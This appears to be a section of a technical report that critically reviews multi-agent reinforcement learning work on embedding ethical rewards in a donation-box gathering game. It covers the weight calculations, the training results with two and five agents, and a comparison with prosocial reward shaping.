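In the donation-box game, an agent with more than enough apples earns an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one and loses 1 for taking one out. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rely on Theorem 3 to say that the designed environment would encourage exactly the same ethical equilibria if the reward for donating were 2.34. This is doubtful, because an agent with a surplus that finds the box full can take an apple out and put it back one step later. With γ = 0.8, doing this once yields an ethical reward of −1 + 0.8 × 0.7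 = −0.44 when donating earns 0.7, but −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87 when it earns 2.34. The researchers' version of step 2 ranks policies by the sum of the two ethical parts, so with the higher reward it would rank moving the same apple in and out of the box above leaving it there.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if each agent has a policy that does best on both the normative part and the evaluative part. No policy does so in the donation-box game, because this trick raises the evaluative value and lowers the normative one. At a reward of 0.7 this conflict doesn't affect the target, but any reward above 1.25 would make the trick worthwhile.

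## A worked case with two agents and a donation box

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried the whole procedure on the donation-box game, which they call the Ethical Gathering Game, and then trained agents to see whether they would learn to share.

### The rules and the rewards

The grid is three cells by four, and each of its three apple cells starts with an apple. At every step each agent chooses one of seven actions: move in one of four directions, stay put, donate an apple to the box, or take one out. An agent collects an apple by stepping onto it and can use the box from any cell.

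Agent 2 is faster, and its only advantage is that it gets the apple when both agents reach for the same one on the ground. If both reach for the last apple in the box, one of them gets it at random.

Nobody eats or dies in the game. An agent keeps every apple it collects unless it donates it, and it counts as a survivor if it holds at least 10 at the end of a run. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built three versions of the game, with boxes that hold 1, 5 or 15 apples. The rewards are the same in all three:

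| Event | Reward | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A step spent with fewer than 10 apples | −1 | Individual |
| Collecting an apple from the ground | +1 | Individual |
| Donating an apple | −1 | Individual |
| Taking from the box with 10 apples or more | −1 | Normative |
| Donating with more than 10 apples, while the box has room | +0.7 | Evaluative |

An agent that has enough apples receives the normative penalty for trying to take more from the box, even if the box is empty, because the researchers consider the attempt itself blameworthy. The reward for donating starts at the eleventh apple, so the designer never rewards an agent for giving up apples it needs to survive. The researchers wrote these rewards by hand to illustrate beneficence, the value of acting for the good of others.

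The published rules are unclear about whether an agent also earns a point for an apple it takes from the box. The description of the coin toss for the last apple mentions a reward for receiving it, but the payoff table includes no such point. *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning* (Torquet Luna, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that rebuilt the game, has the same discrepancy between its prose and its formula. This matters because, with γ = 0.8, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one, so a hungry agent that is far from 10 apples has little reason to use the box without that point.

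### Sharing instead of depletion

An empty apple cell refills with 5% probability at each step, unless an agent is standing on it. With three apple cells, a 400-step test run gives at most 3 × 0.05 × 400 = 60 new apples. If each agent spends the whole run standing on an apple cell, only one cell can refill, and about 20 apples grow. The researchers take 40 as the average. The two agents need 20 between them, so there is usually plenty for both.

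Apples in this game grow back however few are left, so the agents cannot ruin the supply by taking too much. In Harvest, leaving apples on the ground helps other apples grow, but here a ripe apple keeps a new one from growing in its cell. The group therefore collects the most when agents pick apples promptly, and a penalty for overharvesting would make no sense.

Without the ethical reward, the problem is unequal division of the apples. Agent 2's only advantage is that it wins ties, yet it ended up with 80% of the apples when the agents trained on individual reward alone. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also distinguish their version of the game from depletion problems, so success in it is not evidence that the same rewards would protect a shared stock.

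### Fitting the game into 18,432 states

A full description of the game records where both agents stand, how many apples each holds, how many are in the box and which cells have fruit. With up to 40 apples and a box for 5, there are more than 5 million such states. The researchers shrink this number by giving each agent a coarser view:

- The agent sees its own apples in four bands: none, 1 to 9, exactly 10, and more than 10.
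- It sees the box in four bands: empty, one apple, more than one but not full, and full.
- It sees both positions and the three apple cells exactly.

An agent's state combines 12 possible positions for each of the two agents, 4 bands for its own apples, 4 for the box and 2³ = 8 patterns of fruit, which makes 12 × 12 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 18,432 states. With seven actions in each state, an agent has 129,024 values to learn.

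The coarser view hides ethically relevant information. An agent never sees how many apples the other holds, so agent 2 cannot know whether agent 1 needs help. Agent 2 learns to donate when it has a surplus and the box has room, which has the same effect as donating when agent 1 needs help only because agent 1 can empty the box. An agent also cannot tell whether it holds one apple or nine, although that determines how soon it will reach 10. The theorems assume that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, so they do not strictly cover the simplified game.

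### Whether the game qualifies

Before computing a weight, the researchers have to argue that each agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy. They do this informally, by describing one policy that they consider best whatever the other agent does:

1. With too few apples to survive, gather as many as possible from the ground or from the box.
2. With enough apples and a full box, gather only from the ground.
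3. With a surplus and room in the box, donate at once.

They then argue that Condition 1 holds, which means that any weight that makes this behaviour a Nash equilibrium also makes it dominant. As evidence, they give a state in which both agents have a surplus, the box is partly full and no apple is nearby. In that state, an agent's immediate weighted reward is 0.7w − 1 for donating, −w for taking from the box and 0 for anything else, whatever the other agent does in the same step.

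This is persuasive for the donation box, because an agent can donate or refrain from taking without any help. The box also stores the apple until the other agent wants it, so the giver and the taker never have to act at the same time. A game in which a good deed requires two agents to act at once would be a harder test.

The argument is weaker for gathering. Suppose both agents have enough apples, the box is full, and they stand on the same cell with apples on two neighbouring cells, which the map allows. Agent 1 should step onto whichever apple agent 2 does not, because it gets nothing if they choose the same one. Agent 1's best move therefore depends on agent 2's, so no policy is best against every opponent.

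The best time to donate can also depend on the other agent. Suppose an agent holds 11 apples and stands next to a twelfth, and the box has room for two. If nobody else will take the apple, the agent earns the most ethical reward by donating first. If the other agent is about to take it, donating first earns 0.7, while picking up the apple and then donating twice earns 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.64 × 0.7 = 1.01.

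The game therefore does not strictly meet the condition of Theorem 1. The exceptions concern which agent walks to which apple and whether a donation comes a step sooner or later, so the researchers' general account of how agents should use the box still holds. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the results below, which are better read as a test of whether the procedure works when its assumptions hold only roughly.

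### Why the weight has to exceed 1.43

An agent with a surplus loses 1 in individual reward when it donates and gains 0.7w in weighted ethical reward. Donating beats standing still only if 0.7w > 1, so w must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This threshold is the same for both agents and every box size.

The computed weights are higher than 1.43. For the box of capacity 5, the researchers found that agent 1 needs a weight of 2.6 and agent 2 needs 1.6, so they set w = 2.6 for both agents. The final weights were 2.2 for capacity 1 and 1.9 for capacity 15. The researchers do not derive these numbers step by step, but the rules show why 1.43 is too low.

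An agent can't donate and walk towards an apple in the same step, so it has to choose which to do first. Because of discounting, it prefers to collect the larger reward first. If an apple is one step away, the agent chooses between a donation worth 0.7w − 1 and an apple worth 1. It donates first only if 0.7w − 1 is at least 1, which requires a weight w of at least about 2.86.

When the apple is further off, postponing the donation costs more time and the required weight falls. The figures below come from the same reasoning, with γ = 0.8 and an apple that nobody else will take:

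| Steps to the nearest apple | Weight at which the agent donates first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.60 |
| No apple in reach | 1.43 |

All the published weights lie between the two ends of this table, too low to make an immediate donation the best choice in every state. At w = 2.6 a donation is worth 0.82, so an agent next to a free apple does better by picking it up and donating one step later. The researchers may have compared policies only from the start of the game, or the solver may have stopped within some tolerance. In this game the donation is only briefly delayed, but a designer who needs the good deed to come first would need a larger weight.

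The researchers attribute agent 1's higher weight only to its lower efficiency. Lower efficiency could raise the weight by adding risk, because an apple that agent 1 leaves for a step may be gone when it comes back. A 10% chance of that would raise the weight needed for an agent to donate before picking up an adjacent apple from 2.86 to about 3.4.

Weaker agents do not always need more encouragement, however. The 2022 workshop version by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues works through the garbage game with two agents, one of which starts a cell closer to its destination. Using the bin takes each agent one extra step and earns it a discounted ethical value of 2.4. The delay reduces the nearer agent's individual value by 1.68 and the farther one's by 1.18, since the reward of 20 at the destination is less discounted for the nearer agent. Their weights are 1.68/2.4 = 0.7 and 1.18/2.4 = 0.49, so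 the better-placed agent needs the larger weight. In both games the weight reflects how much individual value an agent loses over the rest of the game by behaving well.

The weights also don't rise or fall steadily with the size of the box (2.2, 2.6 and 1.9), and the researchers offer no explanation. A larger box has room for more donations and changes what the agents' coarse view of it hides. Either could shift the point at which donating becomes worthwhile, so a designer who changes the capacity should recompute the weight.

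### Training and results

The researchers trained a pair of agents in each of the three designed environments, and a fourth pair on individual reward alone. Each agent learned separately with Q-learning and treated the other as part of its surroundings. Training lasted 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, or 90 million steps per environment. The agents explored by sometimes acting at random. Each update moved a value part of the way from its old estimate toward the new evidence, and that fraction shrank from 0.9 to 0.05 over training. Each pair then played 50 test runs of 400 steps.

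The table gives the average number of apples at the end of a run, with the standard deviation:

| Environment | Weight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | none | 8.5 ± 2.1 | 34.5 ± 6.9 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box of 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 ± 3.6 | 27.5 ± 5.4 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box of 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 ± 2.4 | 21.4 ± 4.3 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
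| Box of 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 14.6 ± 3.5 | 14.9 ± 0.2 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini ratio measures inequality. In the form the researchers use, the ratio for two agents is the difference between the numbers of apples they hold, divided by their total. It is 0 if they have the same number of apples and 1 if one agent has them all.

In the designed environments, agent 2 first gathers 10 apples for itself and then donates its surplus. Agent 1 takes apples from the box until it also has 10. Once the box is full, both go back to gathering for themselves. These roles aren't fixed. In one run with the largest box, agent 1 donated at steps 220 and 267, after its own survival was secure.

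The one-apple box was enough to save agent 1 in every run because apples passed through it quickly. In the plotted run for this version, agent 2 donated apples between steps 121 and 190, and agent 1 withdrew them between steps 122 and 183. A larger box did not leave agent 1 better off, since it ended with 15.5 apples when the box could hold 1 and 12.4 when the box could hold 15.

Inequality still fell as the box grew, because more of agent 2's apples ended up in the box, where the Gini ratio doesn't count them. At capacity 15, the box held more than a third of all the apples at the end, and neither agent had any further use for them. On these figures, a designer who cares most about the worse-off agent would choose the smallest box, and one who cares most about equality would choose the largest.

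The total number of apples, including those in the box, stayed between 41.5 and 44 in all four environments. The ethical reward therefore changed who had the apples but had little effect on how many were harvested.

The jump from 40% to 100% is large, and the same learning algorithm produced both figures, so the change of reward is the obvious cause. The researchers compared the computed weights only with no ethical reward at all and report no runs at, say, 1.5 or 2, so the results don't show that a smaller weight would have failed. The 50 test runs also reuse one set of trained policies, so the standard deviations measure chance variation during play, not how much the outcome would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

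The experiment also does not test dominance directly, because each agent played only with the partner it had trained with, and that partner had learned to behave ethically too. The same results would appear if the trained policies were only a Nash equilibrium. Pairing a trained agent with one that never donates, or that empties the box whenever it can, would be a more demanding test.

The two-agent game also has just one quick agent with apples to spare. Several such agents would compete for the remaining room in the box, and several needy ones for the apples in it. The researchers left games with more than two agents to later work, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have since produced a five-agent version.

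### Agents that rank the two rewards themselves

The donation box held 5 apples. For comparison, the researchers trained lexicographic agents with a form of Q-learning. Each agent estimated the ethical and individual value of its actions separately and used its second-ranked reward only to break ties.

With ethical reward ranked first, the agents filled the box and both survived, but agent 2 ended with about 5 fewer apples than the 21.4 it had in the designed environment. The agents behaved ethically but did not reach the best-ethical outcome. With individual reward ranked first, they did not use the box. Donating always reduces individual reward by a point, so it rarely ties with the alternatives, and the ethical reward rarely affects the choice.

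Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the 5 missing apples to their use of a single-agent algorithm in a game with several agents, where it isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the designed environment were also separate single-agent learners. Noise in the estimates probably contributed. Once the box is full, gathering an apple and standing still are equally ethical, and an agent should gather. But if it estimates their ethical values as 0.01 and 0.02, it won't treat them as tied and may stand still.

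Torquet Luna's results suggest that the shortfall comes from the algorithm, not the ranking. She trained agents on the same small grid with proximal policy optimisation, a deep learning method that improves a policy in small, limited steps. Agents that ranked ethical reward first learned policies similar to those of agents trained on the merged reward. Two of the same researchers supervised her thesis, so it isn't a fully independent check.

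She prefers ranking on principle, because a merged reward blends the goals into one number and may not reflect their order of priority. This objection loses its force when the weight is large enough, since both approaches then lead to the same policy, but at the published weight of 2.6 they can still differ. Suppose an agent has 11 apples, and another apple is one step away with nobody competing for it. An agent that ranks ethical reward first donates and then picks up the apple, while an agent with the merged reward picks up the apple and then donates. This delays the gift by only one step, but if the ethical act were a rescue, the same delay could decide whether it succeeded.

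## Larger games: approximating the weight with deep learning

The exact procedure requires a value for every state. With five agents on the full-size Gathering map, the donation-box game has more states than the Earth has atoms, so no computer could store a value for each. For games of this size, the designer has to replace value iteration with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network uses the states encountered in training to estimate the values of other states.

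Besides the game's size, the agents' limited view is an obstacle. In the larger game that Mayoral Macau and colleagues built in 2024, each agent sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it. This makes it a partially observable Markov game, which is a Markov game with a set of possible observations for each agent and the probability of each observation. Suppose the only apple is six cells to the left of an agent in one state and six cells to the right in another. The agent sees the same bare ground in both states, so it can't choose a different action in each. Value iteration chooses an action for each state separately, so it would return a policy the agent can't follow.

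The exact method also relies on learning algorithms that provably find a best response in a single-agent problem, as Q-learning does. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues know of no deep learning algorithm with this guarantee, so their approximate method gives up exactness as well as dominance.

### Approximate equilibria

A joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone:

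Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*; s) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*; s) − ε for every agent i, every πᵢ and every s

In Game A with a penalty of 1 for defecting and a weight of 1.9, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 3.1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.1, although an exact equilibrium needs a weight of at least 2.

The 2024 paper extends the idea to ethical behaviour:

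- In an ε-ethical equilibrium, no agent can raise its own ethical value by more than ε.
- In an ε-best-ethical equilibrium, it is also true that no agent can raise its individual value by more than ε by switching to another policy whose ethical value is within ε of the best.
- An ε-ethical Markov game is a weighted game in which at least one ε-Nash equilibrium is an ε-best-ethical equilibrium of the original game.

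If agents can randomise, the definition of an ε-best-ethical equilibrium can exclude agents that always cooperate. In Game A with ε = 0.1, defecting 10% of the time lowers an agent's ethical value by only 0.1, so the policy still counts as nearly ethical, and it earns 0.2 more individual reward against a cooperator. Agents that always cooperate therefore don't meet the definition, though agents that each defect 5% of the time do. The paper defines a policy as a single action for each state, which rules this out, but its trained neural networks do randomise.

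The researchers don't estimate ε for any policy they train, so the definitions describe the goal without showing how close the agents came to it. In their 2025 papers they again require an exact Nash equilibrium, though they acknowledge that their learning algorithms only approximate one.

### The 2024 algorithm

The designer needs one thing in advance, a weight so large that any equilibrium the agents reach will be ethical. The researchers used 10. The steps are:

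1. Train all the agents together on their individual reward plus 10 times their ethical reward. The joint policy they learn is the reference.
2. Train the agents again with a weight of 0.
3. If the latest returns match those of the reference, stop.
4. Otherwise, find for each agent the weight at which its latest policy and its reference policy earn the same total.
5. Take the largest of these weights and the current weight, and add a small margin δ.
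6. Train the agents again at the new weight, and go back to step 3.

If V⁰ᵢ and Vᵉᵢ are agent i's individual and ethical returns, the weight in step 4 is

wᵢ = (V⁰ᵢ(latest) − V⁰ᵢ(reference)) / (Vᵉᵢ(reference) − Vᵉᵢ(latest))

The numerator is the individual reward the agent gives up in the reference, and the denominator is the ethical reward it gains. The weight rises by at least δ each round, so with δ = 0.1 the search takes up to 100 rounds to reach 10. Each round requires training all the agents from start to finish.

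The larger of the two test games has five agents on a map of 16 × 32 cells. An agent needs 15 apples to survive a 500-step episode, and the donation box holds 10. Agents 3 and 5 are efficient and always get the apple they step on, while the other three often don't. Each agent learned separately with proximal policy optimisation, the method Torquet Luna used on the small grid. A training run lasted 80,000 episodes, or 40 million steps.

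This table gives the returns the researchers measured and the weight that the formula gives for each agent:

| Agent | Individual, weight 10 | Ethical, weight 10 | Individual, weight 0 | Ethical, weight 0 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inefficient) | −319.85 | 0.47 | −498.88 | 0.00 | −381 |
| 2 (inefficient) | −335.38 | 0.00 | −499.51 | 0.00 | division by zero |
| 3 (efficient) | −137.98 | 20.92 | −92.82 | −0.53 | 2.11 |
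| 4 (inefficient) | −265.34 | 0.00 | −498.55 | 0.00 | division by zero |
| 5 (efficient) | −164.65 | 15.33 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 2.52 |

Agent 5 needs the largest weight, (−125.33 + 164.65) / (15.33 + 0.28) = 39.32 / 15.61 ≈ 2.52. The paper reports it as 2.51 and adds a margin to get 2.6.

The inefficient agents already prefer the reference, because they earn far more individual reward when others donate. Without donations, each scores almost −500 in 500 steps, so it spends nearly the whole run with fewer than 15 apples. The formula can give the wrong weight for these agents. Suppose agent 2 had sometimes taken an apple it didn't need, so that its ethical return in the reference was −0.1 instead of 0. The formula would give −164.13 / −0.1, or about 1,641. This is an upper limit, since agent 2 prefers the reference at every weight below it, but a careless implementation would adopt it as the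 new weight.

All five agents trained at a weight of 2.6 survived in every one of 1,000 test runs, and the box was full at the end of 95% of them. No agent ever took an apple it didn't need. The reference agents did equally well, with a full box in 96% of runs. At a weight of 0, at least one agent died in every run. The efficient agents' ethical returns at 2.6 correspond to about 30 donations a run for agent 3 and 23 for agent 5, which together are roughly what it takes to feed three agents that need 15 apples each and then fill the box.

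In a smaller version, with three agents on half the map, the search gave a weight of 2.8, and every run had full survival and a full box. Both searches stopped after a single round, so the researchers never tried a weight between 0 and the final one. Weights of 2.6 and 2.8 were therefore enough, but they may not be close to the minimum.

### What changed in 2025

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replaced both main steps in their 2025 conference paper, whose results supersede those of 2024. They now obtain the reference policy with a lexicographic algorithm, which ranks ethical reward first, so the designer no longer has to guess a weight for that step. If the earlier guess of 10 had been too small, the reference agents would have behaved badly, and the method would have searched for a smaller weight that reproduced that behaviour.

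No lexicographic deep learning algorithm existed for several agents, so the researchers extended a single-agent one. During training, a shared network sees every agent's observations and estimates how well things are going, and each agent uses these estimates to improve its own policy. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a workshop version of the same work by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, adds that the algorithm uses Lagrange multipliers, which are penalties it adjusts as it learns, here to stop agents from improving their individual reward at the expense of the ethical one. *Lexicographic multiobjective reinforcement learning* (2022), which deals with a single agent, guarantees a safe policy only in the limit, not while the agent is still learning. That is acceptable for a reference policy because the designer computes it in a simulator.

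The researchers find the weight by binary search instead of the formula. They start with an interval, here 0 to 10, whose lower end is too small and whose upper end is large enough. They train the agents at the midpoint and compare them with the reference. If the agents are about as ethical as the reference, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. Otherwise, it becomes the new lower end. The researchers repeat this until the interval is no wider than 0.2, then use its upper end as the weight.

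The researchers tested two games with five agents, a survival threshold of 40 apples and a box that holds 15. An efficient agent succeeds in 85% of its attempts to gather an apple and an inefficient one in 15%. One game has two efficient agents and the other has four. With two efficient agents, the weights 5 and 2.5 passed, then 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375 failed, so the search returned 2.5. With four efficient agents, it returned 1.71875 after 1.5625 failed. These failures are some evidence, missing in 2024, that slightly smaller weights don't work.

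That evidence is weaker than the narrow intervals suggest, because it comes from one training run at each weight. If the agents had failed to learn at 2.5 by chance, the search would have moved to the interval from 2.5 to 5 and never tested a lower weight. The search also assumes that every weight above the threshold works. This is true for a single agent, whose optimal policy never becomes less ethical as the weight rises, but it can be false in games with several equilibria. For example, raising the weight above 1.25 in the earlier river game with a pleasant left path removed the dominant equilibrium.

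The 2025 paper also separates designing the environment from testing it. In the 2024 paper, the last training run of the search was also the final result. In 2025, the search used agents that trained with a shared critic, the network that estimates values. The researchers then trained new agents in the finished environment, each learning independently. This is a better test, because a third party's agents wouldn't share a critic. Both kinds of agent use versions of proximal policy optimisation, though, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with a very different learning algorithm would behave the same way.

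The new method requires more computation than the 2024 algorithm, which needed three training runs of 40 million steps. For each environment, the new method needed six search runs averaging 70 million steps, which make up the 420 million steps the researchers report, and a reference run of another 80 million. In *Safety embedding*, a work-in-progress report that applies the same idea to safety, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) list heavy computation as a drawback of earlier embedding methods. Much of this work takes place at the Spanish institute IIIA-CSIC, and a June 2026 copy of its publication list, *Ethics*, includes no multi-agent version newer than the 2025 conference paper.

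### Results with five agents

The researchers tested the newly trained agents in 2,000 runs of 500 steps. In the table, each pair of returns gives the reference agents first and the newly trained agents second:

| | Two of five agents efficient | Four of five agents efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All survive, reference agents | 100% | 99% |
| All survive, newly trained agents | 100% | 98% |
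| All survive, agents trained at weight 0 | 10% | 66% |
| Ethical return, efficient agents | 17.6 / 17.9 | 7.1 / 7.3 |
| Ethical return, inefficient agents | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| Individual return, efficient agents | 26.3 / 26.7 | 18.8 / 19.9 |
| Individual return, inefficient agents | −7.8 / −9.8 | −7.9 / −18.1 |

The ethical reward helped most in the game with three needy agents, where survival rose from 10% to 100%. The other game had less room for improvement, because everyone survived in 66% of runs even without the reward.

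The researchers write that the newly trained agents achieve better individual returns than the reference agents. This is true on average for the efficient agents, but the inefficient ones did worse in both games. In the game with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent's return fell from −7.9 to −18.1. The researchers attribute this to the efficient agents having learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the others. Survival rates don't show this loss, because an agent counts as a survivor however long it takes to reach 40 apples.

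Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 one reports how many times the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. As on the small grid, the test runs reuse the same trained agents, so they give little evidence of how another set would behave. The 2025 paper also omits how often the box was full and the number of violations, both of which the 2024 paper reports. The researchers do say that agents took apples from the box only when they had too few.

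### Comparing two whole groups

The 2024 formula compares agent 5 in a group where everyone behaves well with agent 5 in a group where everyone is selfish. This does not test for a Nash equilibrium, because the other four agents' policies are not held fixed, and part of the difference may come from what those agents do.

This can be very misleading, as Games A and B show. Suppose the ethical reward is 1 for cooperating. The reference is mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 to each agent, and at a weight of 0 the agents defect. In Game A, mutual defection is worth 1, so the formula gives (1 − 3) / (1 − 0) = −2. In Game B it gives −1. By the algorithm's estimate, the agents would need no incentive, but cooperation needs a weight of 2 in Game A and 1 in Game B to be a Nash equilibrium. The results are negative because each agent is better off when everyone cooperates, which is true of any social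 dilemma with symmetric payoffs.

With the retraining step, the algorithm works, but slowly. In Game A, it would raise the weight by 0.1 at a time until the weight passed 1, where one agent starts to cooperate while the other exploits it. The formula then gives (5 − 3) / (1 − 0) = 2 for the exploiter, and the next weight, 2.1, works. This takes about a dozen training runs. In Game B, agents that begin by acting at random learn to cooperate once the weight exceeds 1.5, so the search would stop at about 1.6. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at that weight, and agents that started out less cooperative could end up there.

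The formula gives a useful answer in the donation-box game because the efficient agents, who do most of the giving, lose individual reward in the ethical outcome. But even in this game, the answer depends heavily on how well the agents happened to learn. Agent 5 earned −138.02 in individual reward and 15.95 in ethical reward when trained at a weight of 2.6, both better than in the reference. With these figures in place of the reference, the formula would have given agent 5 a weight of 12.69 / 16.23, or about 0.78. That is too low, because at any weight below 1.43 agent 5 would do better to stop donating while the others carried on. The weight is probably low because agent 5 was also better at gathering apples in the later run, and the formula counts that improvement as if it came from behaving ethically.

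The 2025 binary search avoids the formula and tests whether agents that learn together at a given weight become about as ethical as the reference agents. It isn't a Nash test either, because it doesn't check whether one agent could still gain by misbehaving alone. Checking that requires training one agent against the others' frozen policies, which a later section covers.

### Matching returns

Both algorithms compare returns to determine when to stop. The 2024 pseudocode continues until the latest policy is the reference policy, but the text requires only that their returns be equal. Even the returns were not exactly equal, as agent 5's individual return differed from the reference by about 27 points. The researchers judged that the search had converged because the efficient agents' ethical returns, the survival rate and the share of full boxes were close to the reference values.

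In the 2025 paper, the designer subtracts each agent's reference ethical return from its new one and adds up the differences. The weight passes if the sum lies between −4 and 4, so one agent's shortfall can cancel out another's surplus. For the newly trained agents in the game with four efficient agents, the differences are 0.13, 0.13, 0.41, 0.36 and −0.83. They add up to 0.20, almost a perfect match, although the inefficient agent had stopped donating altogether. In the game with two efficient agents, the sum is −2.41, which passes, but the absolute differences add up to 4.03, just outside the limit.

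The tolerance is also generous. In the game with four efficient agents, the reference agents' ethical returns add up to about 29, so a shortfall of 4 is 14% of the total. One efficient agent could lose more than half of its return of about 7 and the weight would still pass. The rule does not use individual returns, so it would not detect the inefficient agent's loss of 10 points.

Even with a perfect match for every agent, behaviour could differ. A donation earns 0.7 and an unjustified withdrawal loses 1, so, ignoring discounting, ten extra donations exactly offset seven violations. The designer can detect this by comparing the normative and evaluative returns separately or by counting violations directly, as the researchers did in 2024.

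Averages can also hide how violations are spread across episodes. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained single agents in Craftax, a survival game, where killing a harmless creature counted as a violation. Some agents were trained to commit at most one violation in each episode, and others to keep only their average number of violations within a budget. One agent of each kind had almost the same mean game return (34.2 and 34.3) and nearly the same violation rate, but the agent with the per-episode budget exceeded one violation in 0.4% of episodes, and the other in 1.3%. In a second task, where the violation was cutting too much wood, the figures at similar game returns were 10% and 55%.

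Singh and colleagues used three seeds for each method, and one run in the wood-cutting task collapsed, so the size of the second gap is uncertain. Their agents also trained without other learners. The embedding tests have the same problem, however, because a mean over 2,000 runs can be the same whether every run goes slightly wrong or a few go badly wrong. With four efficient agents, someone fell short of 40 apples in about 2% of runs, or roughly 40 runs, and a designer would want to look at each of those before trusting the weight.

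## How prosocial reward shaping compares

An ethical weight rewards an agent for its own acts. Most earlier work on sequential social dilemmas instead used prosocial reward shaping, which makes an agent's reward depend on how the other agents fare. A designer who uses it doesn't have to list right and wrong acts. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2020 and were tested on agents that are now old, so their results are useful mainly for comparing the methods and seeing where they fail.

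### A share of the other agent's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied the simplest method. With two agents, agent i's reward becomes

(1 − α) × Rᵢ + α × Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own reward and Rⱼ is the other agent's. A selfish agent has α = 0, an agent that counts both rewards equally has α = 0.5, and a selfless one has α = 1.

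They applied this to Stag Hunts, where cooperating (hunting the stag) is already an equilibrium but a risky one. An agent gets h if both hunt, g if it hunts alone, c if it forages while the other hunts, and m if both forage, with h > c ≥ m > g. It does best to hunt if it expects the other to hunt with at least this probability:

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0. A selfish agent hunts if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to hunt. For an agent with α = 0.2, that threshold falls to 20%. Hunting becomes dominant at α = (m − g)/(c − g), which is 1/3 in this game.

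One prosocial agent can be enough to bring both players to the good equilibrium. Once it always hunts, a selfish partner's best response is to hunt too, and the partner will learn to do so if it keeps learning. The prosocial agent then earns more than it would by foraging, so its owner has a selfish reason to make its reward prosocial and doesn't need anyone else's consent.

The experiments mostly supported this. In the one-shot game, agents received 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and the loss from hunting alone varied. Making one agent prosocial, with α = 0.5, worked almost as well as making both prosocial, because α = 0.5 lowers that agent's p*. If hunting alone gives −4, for example, p* falls from 0.83 to 0.42, so an agent whose partner acts at random does better to hunt.

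A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. On a star-shaped network of five agents, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but one prosocial agent had little effect when every agent played with every other. In the weak-link game, each of five agents loses some reward by making an effort, and the lowest effort determines what everyone gets back. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. An agent helps nobody by raising its effort while another's stays lower. A reward for others' success therefore gives it no reason to try, but an ethical reward for effort would.

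The researchers also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that an agent should play selfishly if its partner can't adapt. Counting others' rewards can also slow learning, because those rewards vary for reasons the agent barely influences.

### Games A and B with shared rewards

The two prisoner's dilemmas, which are again this report's own illustrations, show what happens when cooperation isn't already an equilibrium. Suppose each agent's reward is its own payoff plus a times the other's. This is the same as Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula with a = α/(1 − α), apart from the scale of the rewards.

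In Game A, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 + 3a by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 5a by cooperating and 1 + a by defecting. In Game B, the same comparisons are 3 + 3a against 4, and 4a against 2 + 2a. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the third:

| | Agent's gain from defecting | Other agent's gain if the agent cooperates | a needed to cooperate |
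|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, other cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Game A, other defects | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Game B, other cooperates | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Game B, other defects | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant when a is at least 2/3 in Game A and at least 1 in Game B. In Game A, when a is between 1/4 and 2/3, one agent cooperates and the other exploits it. In Game B, when a is between 1/3 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and agents that start by acting at random tend towards cooperation only if a is above 0.6.

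An ethical weight adds the same amount, *w*, to the reward for cooperating whatever the other agent does. A shared reward adds *a* times the other agent's gain from that cooperation, which depends on what the other agent does. In Game B, cooperating gives a defector 2 more points and a cooperator 3 more, so the added incentive is smallest against a defector, where the temptation to defect is greatest.

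Suppose agent 1 has a = 1 in Game A and agent 2 is selfish. Agent 1 cooperates and gets 0, while agent 2 defects and gets 5. Agent 1 won't learn to defect, because its altered reward is 5 when it cooperates and would be only 2 if it defected. An agent with an ethical weight would be just as easy to exploit if its partner had none. The designed environment avoids this only because the designer changes both agents' rewards.

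Agents that value others' payoffs more than their own can also waste resources. If each of two agents counts the other's apple as worth 2 and its own as worth 1, both may leave the last apple uneaten. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore mostly consider α up to 0.5. At those values, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if doing so raises the total.

### Guilt and envy

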